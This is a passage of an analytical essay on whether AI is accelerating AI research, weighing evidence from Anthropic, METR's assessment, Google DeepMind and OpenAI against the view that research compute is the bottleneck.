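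Training time therefore lowers the top speed of an explosion much more than it lowers the chance that progress accelerates. Trammell's constraint is different, since a low enough π would prevent acceleration even with an r well above 1. The two constraints could also act together. If the need to do research in order limits how much each generation can improve on the last, progress stops accelerating once training runs are as short as they can get.

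Training time could limit the loop and still leave its top speed very high. If each new model had four times the effective compute of the one before, even three-month generations would multiply effective compute by 256 in a year, compared with perhaps tenfold a year from better software now. Ord adds that self-improvement could be dangerous without any lasting acceleration, because making research ten times as fast would bring a decade's worth of progress every year.

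## What do measurements from AI companies show?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. These are evidence of self-improvement only if they show progress that growth in chips, staff and budgets can't explain. A company that doubles its training compute and gets a better model has just moved along a scaling curve. If its models start to improve faster while its training compute grows at the old rate, something else has changed, which could be AI doing research, people finding a new method, or more compute going to experiments.

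The reply to the scaling-law argument is that automated research can speed up software progress. Evidence that AI caused a speedup supports this reply, but evidence that the speedup took a lot of extra compute supports the counter-reply that research still needs compute to run experiments.

Companies measure how much of the research work AI does, how much it speeds up researchers, and how much it speeds up AI progress. These three measures can be very different. For example, AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the two companies' records of overall progress look quite different.

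### From more code to faster research

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025 its share had been a few percent. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

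For a rough estimate, suppose engineers used to split their time equally between coding and other work, AI speeds up only the coding, and the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 1. Engineers then keep the same split, and eight times as much code raises their research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. The result stays between 2.7 and 2.9 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. It would be lower if the extra code were less valuable than the old code, and higher if AI also helped with the other work. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold, which the company thought was somewhat too high.

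AI has also begun to do research with less help. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of research work done by AI with only high-level supervision had risen from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. If that 26 percent took no staff time and nothing else changed, researchers could do about 1.35 times as much work as before (1/0.74). That estimate would be too high if some of the work wouldn't have been done without AI. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one kind of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

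The gains are larger on well-defined problems. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code must have been very inefficient, since in METR's NanoGPT test, where people had already found most of the easy savings, the best agent gained only about 1.5 percent.

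In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments themselves, although people chose the problem and the scoring method. This is good evidence that AI can do more than write code. But the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, which is what the counter-reply predicts when researchers can run only small experiments.

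The evidence on research judgment is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025. The comparison covers only cases where the researcher had chosen badly, so it can show that newer models choose better than older ones, but not that they choose better than people.

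Anthropic argues that progress could keep compounding even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, because most research is trying things and fixing what breaks. It calls large-scale research progress "mostly a function of tools and resources", which determine how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly. This is an argument for automation, but compute is one of those resources, so Anthropic also concedes much of the counter-reply.

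### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at the pace of progress itself. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

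The public version of the assessment centers on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with scores for both released and unreleased models. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
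| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also believable |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made 1.9 years' worth of progress in one year, measured at the earlier pace. METR offers two explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks and are becoming too easy for the newest models.

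Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading hard to defend. One good idea or one large training run could have caused a single jump, but if AI were speeding up research, we would expect a lasting change of pace.

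METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is its most useful finding for the argument about scaling laws, because it means Anthropic did not get the extra progress by moving faster along a fixed curve. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, 80 percent of a doubling means that AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one.

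New methods that people found are one possible source of the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported in April that three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which it attributed to reasoning models. But reasoning models arrived during METR's earlier period, so they are a less convincing explanation for a further speedup after October 2025, though developers may still have been learning how to train them well.

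The 80 percent figure is hard to check because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment. METR writes that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers have to trust its judgment on how much AI contributed.

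Anthropic's public statement was also less striking than what it told METR. Its August risk report described the speedup from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

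These estimates were higher than many people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### What does a doubling imply about researchers?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's estimate to argue that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

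| Quantity | Speedup | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2× | METR's estimate |
| Software progress | 2.5× to 3× | The growth of training compute hasn't sped up, so software has to supply all the extra progress |
| Research labor at the start of the acceleration | 4× to 9× | Labor and experiment compute matter equally, so labor has to rise by the square of the software speedup |
| Research labor now | about 10× | The easiest improvements are gone, so keeping up the new pace takes more effort |

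The range in the second row corresponds to software having supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress. For the third row, Cotra squares a slightly wider range, 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and how much AI contributed to it.

Anthropic's staff informally report productivity gains of about 12 times from the company's internal models, close to the figure of 10 that this reasoning gives. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since the calculation is rough and people are bad at estimating their own productivity. If the reports are right, the gain has about tripled since the survey in March. If r is 1, tripling research effort would put the feedback loop above its threshold as long as Anthropic's models gained less than about seven ECI points over the same period. Giving labor a weight of one half, as Cotra does, lowers that limit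 to about three and a half points.

Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

But a doubling by itself isn't evidence of compounding. In the growth model, a feedback loop with 60 to 67 percent of the strength it needs to sustain itself would eventually make software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast and keep it there, as long as staff and chips kept growing. A large one-time gain in productivity would also speed up progress for a while, until the remaining, harder problems slowed it again. Several more years of data could distinguish these cases, or one more year if the pace doubled again.

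### Did the speedup come from more experiments?

Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute kept growing at its old rate. If it grew faster, the speedup researchers got from AI could have been much smaller. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute is different from experiment compute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to increase its research compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so extra compute for tests becomes more valuable. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

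software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the company also gives them four times as much compute as it otherwise would have, software progress becomes four times as fast. Without the extra compute, it would become 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). On a logarithmic scale, labor therefore supplies 55 percent of the gain and compute 45 percent. Splitting METR's 80 percent in the same proportions attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI's effect on labor and 36 percent to compute.

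METR and Tadepalli could both be right. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful, AI did cause that part of the acceleration, but it couldn't have done so with a fixed stock of chips. A software intelligence explosion would happen without additional chips, so 44 percent is the more relevant figure for it.

Accounts from inside the company give this some support. One researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. Others described trying many more ideas at once, as one would expect if coding used to limit them and experiments now do.

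The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the rise in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. Chips are scarce, and a company that wants more of them for research has to buy them at rising prices or take them from training and paying customers. As Barlark reports, AI's share gets back to 80 percent in his model only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5 times with each doubling. He also thinks it unlikely that Anthropic was simply slow to move compute into research, because leading companies monitor their allocation so closely. These arguments are reasonable, but figures for Anthropic's actual research compute over the past two years would be much better evidence.

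METR's finding that no bottleneck is in sight needs a similar qualification. Tadepalli thinks it holds because Anthropic can keep adding research compute, so it is a forecast for a company with a growing supply of chips.

### Google DeepMind's steady record

Google DeepMind's figures support the counter-reply. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speedup in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to increased compute and organizational investment.

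AI may have contributed to progress even if the index is steady. As ideas get harder to find, keeping a constant pace takes more and more research effort, and AI could have supplied some of the increase. That contribution would still be far from self-sustaining acceleration. The comparison with Anthropic also shows that the share of AI-written code is a poor guide to the pace of progress.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that by late November, shortly after Google launched four Gemini 4 models, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The term here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors, so it doesn't require AI to do the research alone.

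The two accounts could both be right. AI could be a major source of progress without having raised the overall pace of progress, or it could have become much more useful in the weeks between the two accounts. For now, the October report is better evidence because it is based on an index. Kavukcuoglu's remark about a faster release schedule gives some support to the reply, but the company may just be releasing smaller improvements more often.

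### Agents and experiments share the same chips

OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen faster, but this doesn't support either side, because larger training runs and better methods both lower loss. OpenAI's report that coding agents' share of its research compute rose 100-fold in six months is more useful. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so this one must have started at 1 percent or less. A rise from 0.01 to 1 percent would have barely reduced the share left for experiments and other uses, while a rise from 0.5 to 50 percent would have cut it by about half.

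The rise is evidence that OpenAI finds AI labor valuable enough to justify using scarce chips. If experiments were the only thing holding back research, the company would have little reason to run so many agents, so the rise gives the reply some support. But it also shows that automated researchers use chips that could have run experiments. A company pays for human researchers and chips separately, whereas once AI does the research, labor and experiments both draw on the same stock of chips.

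Greenblatt's formula can show what happens when a company divides a fixed stock of chips between AI agents and experiments, if the agents do all the research labor and the amount they do is proportional to the compute that runs them.

| Chips for agents | Chips for experiments | Research output (1 = output at 10 percent for agents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 99.9 percent | 0.08 |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 1 |
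| 55 percent | 45 percent | 1.9 |
| 90 percent | 10 percent | 1.2 |

Raising the agents' share from 0.1 to 10 percent multiplies research output by 12. Output peaks when the share reaches 55 percent, at less than double its level at 10 percent. A real company also has human researchers, so its first gain would be smaller.

A company can therefore increase the share 100-fold only once. Doing so could produce a large acceleration, but it would end once agents and experiments were in balance. Further gains would have to come from more chips or better software, including more capable models and more efficient inference.

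### Which data are missing?

Capability benchmarks are the most common data on automated research, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that they may not reflect how much companies actually automate or what the wider effects are. A model could do well on research tasks without speeding up the slowest part of a project.

Every company discussed here was adding compute during the period it measured, so even a perfect estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic would not show how fast progress would be with a fixed stock of chips. A company could estimate that better by tracking how much training compute its newest methods save at several fixed scales, and by giving some teams better AI researchers but no more compute. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not publish them.

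Companies could more easily disclose how fast their research compute has grown, and that figure alone would narrow the range considerably. Suppose software progress at Anthropic is 2.5 times as fast as before. If research compute stayed on its old trend, the whole speedup came from something other than compute growth above trend, and most of it could in principle have happened without extra chips. If research compute rose to 2.5 times its old trend, the extra compute accounts for a factor of 1.5 under Greenblatt's formula, which leaves only about 1.7 for better research labor.
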